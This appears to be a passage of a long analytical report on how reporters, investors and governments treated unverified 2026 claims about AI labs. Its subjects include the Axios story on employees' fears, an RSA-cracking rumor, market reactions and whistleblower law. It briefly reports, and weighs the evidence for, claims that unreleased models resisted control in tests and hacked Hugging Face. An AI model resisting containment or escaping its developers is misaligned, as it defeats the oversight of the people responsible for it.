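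So many sources at two companies are good evidence that the worry is widespread and not confined to one unhappy team. Some people also expressed it under their own names, including Anthropic's alignment lead, who had posted in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But Mills did not conduct a survey, and the two companies employ thousands of people, so "many employees" could mean fifty people or half the workforce.

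The sources are much weaker evidence of what the models can do, because many of them may have been alarmed by the same test. The article doesn't give a test result or cite an internal document for the claim that the models resist control. A log of one such incident would have supported it better than several more interviews. Under AP's distinction between information and opinion, the employees' fear is information about them, while "this model can't be released safely" is their opinion of the model. It is an informed opinion if they have worked with the model, and Mills describes some of her sources as having "direct knowledge" of what releasing the models would mean.

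The article also mentions evidence that does not depend on the sources. An unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The proof shows that the models are very capable, and the hack shows that labs have failed to contain at least some of them, but neither shows that the newest models can't be made safe. Mills noted that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

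Both companies replied, and neither disputed that staff were worried. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Both spokespeople described company policy and did not confirm or deny what the models did in tests. Either company would also have found it hard to deny that many of its employees were afraid, so the lack of a denial adds little evidence.

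Mills's first sentence attributed this view to "many employees", but Axios left "many" out of its headline, *AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release*. The headline also added "ever", although some of the insiders believed the problem could be solved.

Other sites retold the story within a day. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) left out "many" and "unreleased", though the passage quoted beneath it had both. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, used a milder verb in the headline but also dropped "many" from the line below it. Raw Story published the most dramatic version, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), about five hours after the original. The celebrity gossip site TMZ published one of the more restrained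 versions, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), which labeled the claim as a report and attributed the strongest view to "some" employees in its summary.

| Version | Who is worried | What they think |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, first sentence | "many employees" | The strongest internal models can't be released safely |
| Axios, headline | "AI employees" | The models are too powerful to release, ever |
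| Slashdot, headline | "Employees" | Models are too unsafe to release, ever |
| Faisal, line below the headline | "Employees" | "Some of" the strongest unreleased models can't be released safely |
| TMZ, summary | "Employees", of whom "some" hold the strongest view | The models are a concern, and some should never come out |
| Raw Story, headline | "AI staffers" | They are "secretly terrified" |

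Each change is small and headlines have to be short, but "employees fear" without "many" sounds like the view of the whole staff, and someone who reads only headlines won't learn that the insiders disagreed.

Qualifiers disappear even faster when sites copy one another. Suppose each retelling has an 80% chance of keeping the word "many", and nobody puts it back once it is gone. The chance that it survives five successive retellings is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. A writer who goes back to the original article can restore the word, which is a good reason to link to the original rather than the latest copy.

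### How three outlets worded the encryption rumor

The rumor about encryption began circulating the same week. Nature, the Guardian and MIT Technology Review covered it before Anthropic published its papers on the evening of November 30.

| Outlet | How it presented the claim | Whom it relied on | Doubt it expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, November 26 | A headline asking whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption" | An unnamed rumor, in the headline | A question mark and the word "rumoured" |
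| The Guardian, November 28 | A headline about revelations that "could cause global chaos" | Scott Aaronson, by name | No company had announced such a discovery |
| MIT Technology Review, November 30 | A rumor that had caused a frenzy of speculation | Aaronson, by name, and his unnamed sources | There was little evidence, and it was too early to judge the threat |

America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that tracked the rumor, quotes Nature's full headline, which begins with a question but goes on to say that a "bombshell" had stunned scientists. Describing their reaction makes it sound as though something had definitely happened.

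Aaronson told the Guardian that there were well-founded rumors of AI breakthroughs on mathematical problems related to encryption, Science and Technology Daily reports. The Guardian added that such breakthroughs might soon make it easier for hackers to read bank transactions, diplomatic cables and private email. But Aaronson had made clear on his blog the day before that he was vouching only for a result that posed no immediate danger. The consequences the Guardian described came from rumors that he couldn't trace. Quoting a respected expert near a description of a disaster can make it seem that the expert predicted it.

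MIT Technology Review seems to have handled the story best. According to Newsroom America, it explained how talk of a bombshell had turned into a rumor about factoring, so readers could see that the more specific claim came later. It also explained why recent results made the rumor somewhat more plausible. It made one small addition by describing Aaronson as virtually certain about Anthropic and OpenAI, when his sentence referred only to "the labs". Naming the companies was a reasonable guess, because he had been discussing both companies' mathematics, but readers couldn't tell that it was a guess.

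Smaller outlets were less careful. The News International asked in its headline whether the labs were hiding a breakthrough, but its text said that the revelations "are going to disrupt" the world's finances once they came out. Tangermann's article, by contrast, had an alarming headline about the German agency but a fairly careful text. Tangermann acknowledged that Anthropic's planned announcement might be unrelated to the rumors and repeated Reuters' caution that the sources hadn't said whether there was an immediate threat.

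Once Anthropic's papers were out, reporters had to explain which part of the rumor the papers had settled. Science and Technology Daily did this well on December 2, reporting that the papers partly confirmed what Aaronson had said but did not show whether the labs had other discoveries that posed an immediate threat.

### What research has found about rumors in the news

The best-known study of the subject is *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015), a report by the journalist Craig Silverman for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Silverman analyzed more than 1,500 news articles about over 100 rumors that circulated online between August and December 2014. According to Big Think, his team recorded separately whether each article's headline and text supported the claim, debunked it or merely reported that it existed, which let them see when the two disagreed.

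Silverman found that many news organizations ran headlines declaring a claim true above articles that treated it as unverified. He called this "a fundamentally dishonest practice". Others turned the claim into a question or added "reportedly", but according to the research he reviewed, readers still came away misinformed. Many sites did no checking of their own and linked to other articles, which often linked to others in turn. The chain often ended at just a social media post.

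He also found that news organizations were inconsistent at best in following up on the rumors they had repeated. A rumor attracts the most readers while it is new, and a reporter who has spent ten minutes rewriting another outlet's story has little reason to return to it.

Research on social media suggests how much this matters. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, which Silverman summarizes, counted tweets about three false rumors that followed the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013.

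| False rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the race | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| The US government was involved | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| A certain university student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections worked best against the rumor about the student and eventually outlasted it, probably in part because the police named the real suspects, which gave people a true story to replace the false one. A true explanation may also have helped against the encryption rumor, since reporters could explain from November 30 what the "bombshell" really was. OpenAI's board gave no such explanation for firing Altman in 2023, so people had little to replace the Q* story with.

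Corrections also tend to reach different people than the rumors do. Researchers at the University of Michigan studied a false report that the musician Jay-Z had died, and found that people who saw only the rumor outnumbered those who saw the correction by 50%. On Facebook, most shares of false or partly false rumors came after someone had posted a link to the fact-checking site Snopes underneath.

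These findings need some care when applied to AI labs. The tweets came from the public, not news organizations, and the data are from 2014. Silverman's rumors included many viral hoaxes that a reporter could have disproved with a few calls, such as a woman's claim to have had a third breast implanted. Nobody could have disproved the RSA rumor that way. His team also looked for rumors partly by searching for words such as "unverified" and "unconfirmed", so they may have missed false claims that every outlet reported as fact. Still, the Axios report lost its qualifiers in retellings, in the way he described.

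### Whether to publish at all

The main argument for publishing an unverified claim is that the public may be in danger and have no other way to find out. AP cites Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as stories that anonymous sources exposed. Employees who think their company is taking a dangerous risk can complain to its executives, but several of Mills's sources feared that those executives would put profits first.

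Coverage can also draw out better information. During the weekend of rumors, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan wrote under his own name that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some completely wrong. Science and Technology Daily asked whether the discoveries would have become public in good time without Aaronson and the others who talked. Anthropic's lattice papers probably would have, because the company had been circulating drafts since November 16. It is less clear whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged on December 5 would have, though both companies had their own reasons to speak by then.

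One objection to reporting unverified rumors is that coverage makes them more believable without making them more likely to be true. Silverman describes how one site's report gives a claim a "stamp of credibility", and others then repeat it until readers believe it because they see it everywhere. Recht called the encryption coverage "irresponsible rumor mongering". Ordinary readers could also do little with the news, since customers can't replace their bank's encryption. A newspaper that prints an unverifiable claim may never be able to correct it.

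Axios was justified in publishing its November story. It had many sources for its central claim, that employees were worried, and the public has a legitimate interest in that worry even if it turns out to be mistaken. The headline, though, should have kept the word "many". The other November story, that a lab had broken RSA, had no known source with direct knowledge, so stating it as fact would have violated both AP's and Reuters' rules. A newsroom could responsibly report only that people were spreading the claim.

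Reuters "aims to report the facts, not rumours", but makes an exception for rumors that move financial markets, because its readers need to know why prices are changing. It then tries to confirm or disprove them. One could make a similar exception for a rumor that millions of people have already heard. Staying silent at that point doesn't protect anyone and leaves readers with whatever the least careful sites have written. Silverman recommended a "middle ground between mindless propagation and wordless restraint", in which news organizations report on a rumor early but add information such as where it came from and what evidence exists.

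America 2.0, a newsletter about information warfare, tried this with its RSA tracker, which it opened on November 28 as a draft. The page rated the claim "low" and listed in advance what would change the rating:

- "Low" means that there is only a rumor.
- "Mixed" requires a published method or a statement from a lab.
- "Credible" requires a check by outside cryptographers, or a repeatable demonstration on a key that isn't trivially small.
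- "Confirmed" requires that others can repeat a break of full-size RSA keys.

A scale like this makes it harder for an editor to raise the alarm just because more people are talking. But it measures public evidence, not probability, so if a lab had broken RSA and kept quiet, the page would still have shown "low". Labs could make such ratings more informative by sharing, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked, which attacks they had tried, which systems had held up, and how much computing power and effort they had spent on each. Reporters could then tell readers both that nobody had announced breaking RSA with AI and how hard anyone had tried.

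Even without that information, a newspaper could have written a short, accurate article on November 28 that would have needed no correction two days later. It only had to distinguish the coming theoretical result, which Aaronson had described the day before, from the RSA claim, for which nobody had offered evidence.

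## How markets price an unconfirmed breakthrough

An investor who waits for a rumor to be confirmed may have to trade at a much worse price. When people began repeating on November 27, 2026 that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, owners of bitcoin and technology shares had to decide whether to sell on a claim they couldn't check. Such decisions move prices, but the size of a move can be used to estimate how likely the rumor is to be true only under assumptions that seldom hold for rumors about AI labs.

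### From a price move to a probability

Suppose investors agree that a share would lose 20% of its value if a rumor were confirmed and nothing if it were refuted. If they think the rumor has a 15% chance of being true, they should value the share about 3% lower, because 15% of 20% is 3%. An outsider who sees the 3% fall can work backwards:

price move ≈ probability that the claim is true × effect on the price if it is true

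so the implied probability is 3% ÷ 20% = 15%. These numbers are invented. Strictly, the formula measures a *change* in belief. If investors had already given the claim a 5% chance before the rumor spread, the old price reflected that, and a 3% fall means they now put the chance at about 20%.

The 20% is usually the least reliable number. No lab has publicly broken RSA-2048, so nobody has seen how a confirmed break affects a share price. If the true effect were 10%, the same 3% fall would imply a probability of 30%, and if it were 40%, only 7.5%. For many AI rumors, investors can't even agree whether the price should rise or fall.

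Other news also affects the share price on the same day. If the stock market fell 1%, the rumor can explain only about 2 points of the share's 3% fall, which lowers the implied probability to 10%. Economists therefore subtract the market's return from the share's return and call the difference the abnormal return. This removes the effect of market-wide news, but not of other news about the same company.

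Traders also bet on how other traders will react. Someone who is sure a rumor is false may still sell, expecting others to panic and push the price down, and plan to buy back at the lower price. The fall then partly reflects how much panic traders expect. Anyone who has bet on a lower price also gains from spreading the rumor. If people see the price fall and conclude that someone has inside information, they are counting the rumor twice, because the rumor caused the fall.

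### What happened after 501 takeover rumors

Takeover rumors are the best-measured comparison. Like rumors about AI labs, they come mostly from anonymous sources, and the company often refuses to comment, but researchers can check later whether a bid was made. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) collected 501 takeover rumors from newspapers between 2000 and 2011. It traced each rumor to the first article and counted it as accurate if a public bid followed within a year, even if the deal later failed.

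By that test, 167 of the rumors, or 33%, came true. On the day of the first article, the rumored target's shares rose an average of 4.3% more than the market. Over the next ten days they lost 1.4% relative to the market, so investors had believed the rumors somewhat too readily.

Investors could partly tell accurate takeover rumors from inaccurate ones. Shares in the targets of accurate rumors rose 6.9% on the first day, compared with 3.0% for the others. When no bid followed, the shares eventually lost everything they had gained, including a rise before the article reporting the rumor appeared.

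Ahern and Sosyura put the usual gain for a takeover target's shareholders at 15% to 20%. Dividing the first-day rise of 4.3% by those figures gives an implied probability of 22% to 29%. Since 33% of the rumors came true, investors look too skeptical, yet the shares then fell. The likely explanation is that the shares had already risen about 3% in the 20 days before publication, perhaps because some traders had heard the rumor first. The full rise of about 7.3% implies a probability of 37% to 49%, which drops to 30% to 39% after the later fall, close to the true rate. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the first-day rise alone can give the wrong answer about whether investors overreacted.

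Accurate articles were more likely to mention a takeover price, discuss possible bidders and describe advanced talks. Articles that used many words such as "maybe" and "appears" were less likely to prove right, as were rumors about large, famous companies. Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had studied journalism or specialized in the target's industry. Investors did not fully account for any of these factors.

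Susan Shu and colleagues studied more than 300 merger rumors that circulated on Twitter between 2009 and 2014, according to Boston College. Heavily tweeted rumors were no more likely to come true, but heavy retweeting was associated with a larger temporary distortion of the share price.

The one-third success rate for merger rumors doesn't apply to rumors about AI. A merger is a single event that the companies have to announce, while a lab may never say whether it has a rumored model. Even for mergers, the rate depends on the deadline, and only 16% of the rumors came true within a month. The finding about famous companies is more useful, because frontier labs attract the kind of readership that seems to tempt newspapers into printing weak rumors.

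The finding about details needs care, because a detail is good evidence only if an insider is more likely to have supplied it than someone embellishing the story. A takeover price in an article probably came from someone close to the talks. "RSA-2048" was far more precise than Scott Aaronson's "bombshells", but it was the part of the encryption rumor with no known source.

### The Claude Mythos leak

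In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft material about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in an unsecured data store. According to the report, quoted in Awesome Capital's *AI Disruption Back* (2026), the model posed "significant cybersecurity risks". An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model with early customers and called it "a step change". Investors therefore knew the model existed but could not check how well it could hack.

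On Friday, March 27, shares of cybersecurity companies fell. By 11:15 a.m. in New York, CrowdStrike had lost 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). Other accounts put CrowdStrike's loss at about 6% or 7%, probably because they took the price at different times. The best single figure is the 4.5% loss in the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds many of these shares, reported the next day in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* (Nath, 2026).

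The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 1% that day, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), so the fund fell roughly 3.5 percentage points more than the index. The leak is the most plausible cause, since so many security companies fell together just after the report. AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos' leak sparks AI fear* notes that markets were also reacting to geopolitical news, but that news would not obviously hurt security companies more than others.

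Turning the 3.5 points into a probability is much harder, because investors disagreed about how a better hacking model would affect these companies. Some feared that AI would do the companies' work more cheaply. Analysts at the investment bank Stephens argued that a model like Mythos might instead increase the threats that customers need protection from (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). If they were right, the shares should have risen. Analysts at another bank, Berenberg, thought the abilities were not new in principle, because Claude could already help find and fix flaws in code.

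Secrecy may have had little to do with the fall. Quinn reports in *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* that several of the same shares had dropped on February 23 after Anthropic openly launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs. Investors may have been reacting both times to the same worry about competition from AI.

The leak described Mythos Preview accurately, and the model went on to find the attack on HAWK that summer. But investors who judged the model correctly could still misprice the shares, because their value depends on the companies' profits for years to come.

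### Bitcoin and the encryption rumor

Bitcoin was an obvious asset to sell during the encryption scare of November 2026, because its ownership depends on digital signatures. It trades day and night and has no official closing price. The prices in this table for November 28 and December 1 and 5 come from Berkowitz (2026), *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, and the price for November 30 comes from 채 (2026), *머스크, AI 암호 해독 소문에 "들었다" 했지만 테슬라·스페이스X는 비트코인 안 팔았다* ("Musk said he had 'heard' the rumor of AI codebreaking, but Tesla and SpaceX did not sell their bitcoin").

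| Date | Bitcoin price | What the public had heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 28, 8 a.m. in New York | $59,166 | The RSA claim had been on X for about a day |
| November 30 | about $59,600 | Elon Musk had said he had heard the rumor from several people, and Anthropic had not yet published |
| December 1 | $61,243 at the peak | Anthropic's papers were out and did not affect RSA |
| December 5 | $43,303 at the lowest | US agencies had warned of further discoveries |

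Bitcoin rose slightly as the RSA rumor peaked. If traders had believed that proof of a break would cut the price by 90%, even a 5% chance of such proof should have lowered it by about 4.5%. These prices would not show a first reaction on Friday, November 27, and some traders may have reasoned that bitcoin does not use RSA for its signatures. But nothing in the table suggests that the RSA claim caused a crash, and Musk's own companies kept their coins.

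The crash came after December 2, when government agencies and companies jointly urged organizations to upgrade their security. Berkowitz links the selling to that warning and to reports of major advances at the labs. Bitcoin fell 29% from its peak on December 1 to its low on December 5. The total value of cryptocurrencies fell by $203 billion, or about 11%, in one day. By then, traders had more to go on than anonymous posts, because the government had confirmed that there were discoveries. But it had not identified the weak methods, so owners still couldn't tell whether their coins were at risk.

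The formula's answer would vary widely with the assumed loss. If broken signatures would destroy 90% of bitcoin's value, a 29% fall implies a probability of about a third. If developers could switch to new signatures in time to limit the loss to 50%, the same fall implies nearly 60%.

Borrowing makes both numbers doubtful. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000, borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of bitcoin. A 20% fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the lender sells the coins before the price gets that low, whatever the trader thinks about encryption. The sale pushes the price down further and triggers more forced sales. More than 500,000 traders went through such sales, and on the Friday evening bitcoin fell about 10% in half an hour. Forced selling explains that drop better than a sudden change of mind about cryptography.

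Some coverage also blamed the scare for losses that came before it. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem*, writes that encryption panic had "routed" bitcoin, which had fallen more than 40% since September 4. A fall that large implies an early September price of at least about $72,000, so bitcoin had already lost at least 18% by the morning of November 28, when the RSA claim was a day old. Investors had also withdrawn $5.5 billion from bitcoin funds during November.

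### Quantum computing companies

In theory, the rumor should have hurt companies that build quantum computers. Codebreaking is one of the few uses for which these companies can give investors a date. IonQ, for example, has said that a machine able to crack RSA-2048 could arrive in 2028 or 2029. If an AI lab cracked it first, governments would have less reason to hurry to pay for quantum computers, and the US government supplied about 40% of IonQ's revenue in 2025.

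Investors were already discussing whether AI could break encryption when the rumor appeared on November 27. Prior (2026) reported in *AI Could Beat Quantum To The Encryption Prize* on November 24 that the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch expected AI to break public-key encryption well before quantum computers could. Over the previous month, D-Wave's shares had fallen 36%, Rigetti's 28% and IonQ's 25%. These losses came before the rumor, so they can't be a reaction to it. The companies also had other troubles, such as Rigetti's three straight years of shrinking revenue.

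In December IonQ's shares moved the other way. *IonQ (NYSE: IONQ) Stock Surge Fades* (Scott, 2026) reports that they jumped by more than 10% after the US National Security Agency's warning about encryption, and fell by more than 10% to $30.99 a day later. Buyers may have thought that any alarm about encryption was good for quantum computing, though the discoveries behind this one had come from AI. The quick reversal suggests that many of them changed their minds, or had only hoped to resell at a higher price.

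### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares rose steeply while the rumor spread. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they sold for $83 each in the initial offering and closed at just over $97 on their first day, November 19, when US indexes were at seven-month lows. The following week they fell as low as $73.85. They then rebounded, with gains of 10.98% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and 15.86% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). The table's closing prices for November 25 and 27 are calculated from those percentages and the November 30 close.

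| Trading day | Anthropic's close | Anthropic's change | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 25 | about $82.80 | Up | – | – |
| November 27 | about $91.90 | +10.98% | +2.31% | +1.61% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.86% | +1.45% | +0.64% |

Anthropic beat the Nasdaq by about 9 points on the first day of the RSA rumor and by about 14 on the next trading day. A good day for technology shares doesn't explain a gap that large on its own. The rumor is one possible explanation, since investors might have valued a lab more highly if they thought it could break codes that no one else could.

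Other evidence counts against the idea that the RSA claim drove the rally. The shares had already started to recover on November 25 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), two days before the claim appeared. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a plan for federal oversight of AI (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal*, 2026). Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) points to favorable analysts and the coming launch of futures on the shares.

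If the RSA story had caused the rise, the shares should have fallen somewhat after Monday evening, when Anthropic's papers turned out to have nothing to do with RSA. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that they were instead trading at about $119.68 on December 3, 12% above Monday's close. Later good news could have hidden a fall, so this doesn't prove that the rumor had no effect, but nobody has shown that it had one. A newly listed company's shares also often swing widely while investors work out what it is worth.

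### What investors could trade on Q*

When the Q* story appeared on November 22, 2023, OpenAI was private, so the public could not trade its shares. Microsoft was the closest substitute, but it was worth about $2.8 trillion, which made its shares a poor measure of the rumor. If a confirmed breakthrough had added $50 billion to Microsoft's value, and investors gave the story a 10% chance, the shares should have risen by less than 0.2%. They move more than that on most days. US exchanges were also closed the next day for Thanksgiving.

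It was also unclear whether Microsoft would gain. Its rights covered only OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", so a real step toward AGI might have brought those rights closer to ending. An investor could have bought shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, on the theory that a method needing "vast computing resources" would increase demand for chips, but those shares also depended on every other AI company's plans.

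### Betting on the claim itself

Prediction markets seem to avoid many of these problems because people can bet directly on whether an event will happen, without having to guess how it would affect a company's profits. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 12 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 12% likely.

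A bet's outcome can depend on the exact wording of the contract, even for something as simple as a model release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it four months later, so a bet on an announcement that year would have won and a bet on a release would have lost. A contract on the release of o1 by the end of September 2024 would have depended on whether o1-preview counted. Claude Mythos Preview went to selected partners but not to the general public, so a contract on its release would depend on whether limited access counted.

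Contracts on AGI are worse. Here is how four imaginary contracts, each running to the end of 2026, would have stood after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September:

| The contract pays if... | Position after Brockman's remark |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI executive says publicly that the company has built AGI | Disputed. Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept", and Altman had retracted the literal sense of a similar remark |
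| OpenAI formally declares that it has achieved AGI | Not met. Brockman avoided calling it a formal declaration |
| The expert panel from the Microsoft agreement verifies AGI | Almost impossible to meet. The companies dropped the arrangement in April |
| OpenAI has AGI | Nobody could settle it without first choosing a definition |

A trader whose opinion of OpenAI's models never changed could have won or lost money, depending on which contract they bought. Another weakness of contracts that depend on an announcement is that Altman or Brockman could trigger a payout with a single sentence, so the prices of these contracts partly reflect guesses about what executives will choose to say.

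A secret that never comes out raises a different problem. To pay anyone, a market has to replace "the lab has it" with something that people can observe, such as "evidence will emerge by December 31 that the lab has it". The play-money market on whether some lab had believed it had AGI before October 2023 did this. Leaving aside false evidence, the price then combines two probabilities:

price ≈ P(the claim is true) × P(evidence emerges in time, if it is true)

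The traders' estimate of 10% could mean that they gave the claim a 10% chance and were sure the truth would come out, or that they gave it a 50% chance and thought a lab would keep such a secret four times out of five. A "no" result at the deadline would mean that nobody had produced the evidence, but the claim could still be true.

Long waits also keep the prices of unlikely claims too high. Suppose everybody is certain that a claim is false, but a bet against it won't pay its $1 for another year. If savings accounts pay 4%, that dollar is worth only about 96 cents today, so nobody will pay more than that for the bet. A bet on the claim can then stay at around 4 cents although no one believes it. Some markets reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money. In markets that don't, a price of 3 or 4 cents on a far-off AGI contract is hardly evidence that anyone takes the claim seriously.

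### When the bettor works at the lab

Employees have their greatest advantage in contracts on release dates. Anyone who knows that a model will come out on Thursday, researcher or not, can buy at 30 cents and collect $1 by the weekend, with little risk beyond a delay.

Some economists see a benefit in insiders' betting, because it moves the price toward the truth and everyone else can see the price. An insider betting on a rumor about a lab would be like an anonymous source who loses money when wrong. However, an outsider who sees a contract jump from 30 to 80 cents can't tell whether an employee bought it or a few people read the same post on X. When few people trade a contract, a modest sum can move its price, so someone could also buy it to make a rumor look well informed.

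Insiders profit at the expense of the people who bet against them, who will trade less if they expect to lose. The chance to profit also gives staff a reason to leak, or to time an announcement to suit their bets. An employee who trades on a confidential release date may be breaking an agreement with the lab. On exchanges regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, such a trade can also be fraud under a rule the agency modeled on Rule 10b-5.

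Insiders have less to gain from betting on the most frightening rumors. An employee who knows that the lab has secretly broken an encryption method could bet that evidence will emerge by a certain date, but would lose if the lab kept the secret past that date. A low price on such a contract is therefore weak evidence that the secret doesn't exist, even if insiders are free to trade.

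## What governments and courts do with unverified claims

Governments can investigate a rumor in ways that investors and reporters can't. They can question executives under threat of prosecution, demand documents, test a model before its release and stop a line of research. US officials used several of these powers in response to the encryption discoveries of 2026. They acted mostly in private, so outsiders now also have to judge rumors about what the government did.

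### Asking the lab in private

Asking a lab about a claim in private is quick and takes little effort. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

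A lab's answer to a government official deserves more trust than its answer to a reporter, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime and because the lab can show officials evidence that it would never publish. But officials still hear only what the lab knows and decides to mention, and a lab with no secret breakthrough has as much trouble proving that in private as in public.

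Officials may know about a claim and still tell the public nothing. On November 30, Reuters asked three federal bodies about the rumored weakness, and none replied immediately. By then the private talks had been going on for months, and the government had held drafts of Anthropic's lattice papers for two weeks, as Otto reported.

### Demanding documents

Documents can show who at a lab knew what, and when, which is the evidence needed to settle whether the lab hid something. An individual member of Congress can only ask for them, as Rep. Casar did in September 2026, but a committee can subpoena them. The European Commission can demand documentation from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. If a company refuses or gives a misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

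A demand for documents has to describe them, and rumors are often too vague for that. In 2024, for example, a request for every file that mentioned Q* could have missed files that used the later name, Strawberry. Documents also record what people believed, which may be wrong. An email calling a result a historic breakthrough may show only that its author was excited. No number of documents can prove that a lab has no secret breakthrough, because the important one may be missing.

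### Testing the model

Officials can test a model to find out what it does without relying on the lab's description. An examiner could confirm the RSA claim by supplying a fresh 2,048-bit number and getting its factors back. New mathematics takes more work to check. Green points out that even when a computer has verified a proof, experts often have to check that the theorem as written is the one that matters.

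A failed test reveals much less. The labs thought breaking encryption might take a great deal of computing power, so a model could fail a test that uses little of it and still succeed with more. The lab might also have a stronger model that it didn't hand over. And if the secret is a finished proof saved in a file, testing the model may not find it.

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei calls this something like "a secret regulatory regime", though the article ends by praising the government's approach. If the account is right, officials know far more about unreleased models than outsiders assumed. But the article doesn't name the rejected models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether an unreleased model failed a government test or was too expensive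 to sell.

### Protecting staff who report

An employee can tell officials which project to ask about, what its files are called and which model to test. Confidentiality agreements and company shares discourage employees from sharing this information, and whistleblower laws are meant to make sharing it less risky.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some models that the public never sees. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The larger companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which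 makes their denials slightly more credible.

How much this helps depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Models that resist containment, like those in Mills's Axios report, could well qualify. A mathematical attack on encryption arguably doesn't qualify if researchers supervised the work and nobody used the result, no matter how much damage it could do. The labs told the federal government about their discoveries, but SB 53 may not have required them to tell California.

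SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A mathematician who finds a code-breaking result may not count as a covered employee, and the law doesn't protect anyone who tells a newspaper. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports, so outsiders should learn whether there were any.

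Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model before its release. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks signatories for a detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the EU market. Signatories of its safety chapter also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. But the Act mostly regulates models on the market. It may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research, and rumors of hidden advances are often about such models.

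US federal law already protects lab employees at publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. That would cover someone who believed the company had misled investors by denying a rumor, but not someone whose only worry was public safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would fill much of this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program.

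A report to an official is still an unverified claim, but it is more useful than a post on X because the official knows who made it, can ask how that person knows, and can then demand relevant documents or run a test.

### The warning of December 2

Some precautions are worth taking whether or not a rumor is true. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies urged industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly. They assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but they consulted the companies in reaching that assessment, so it was not a fully independent check on the companies' account.

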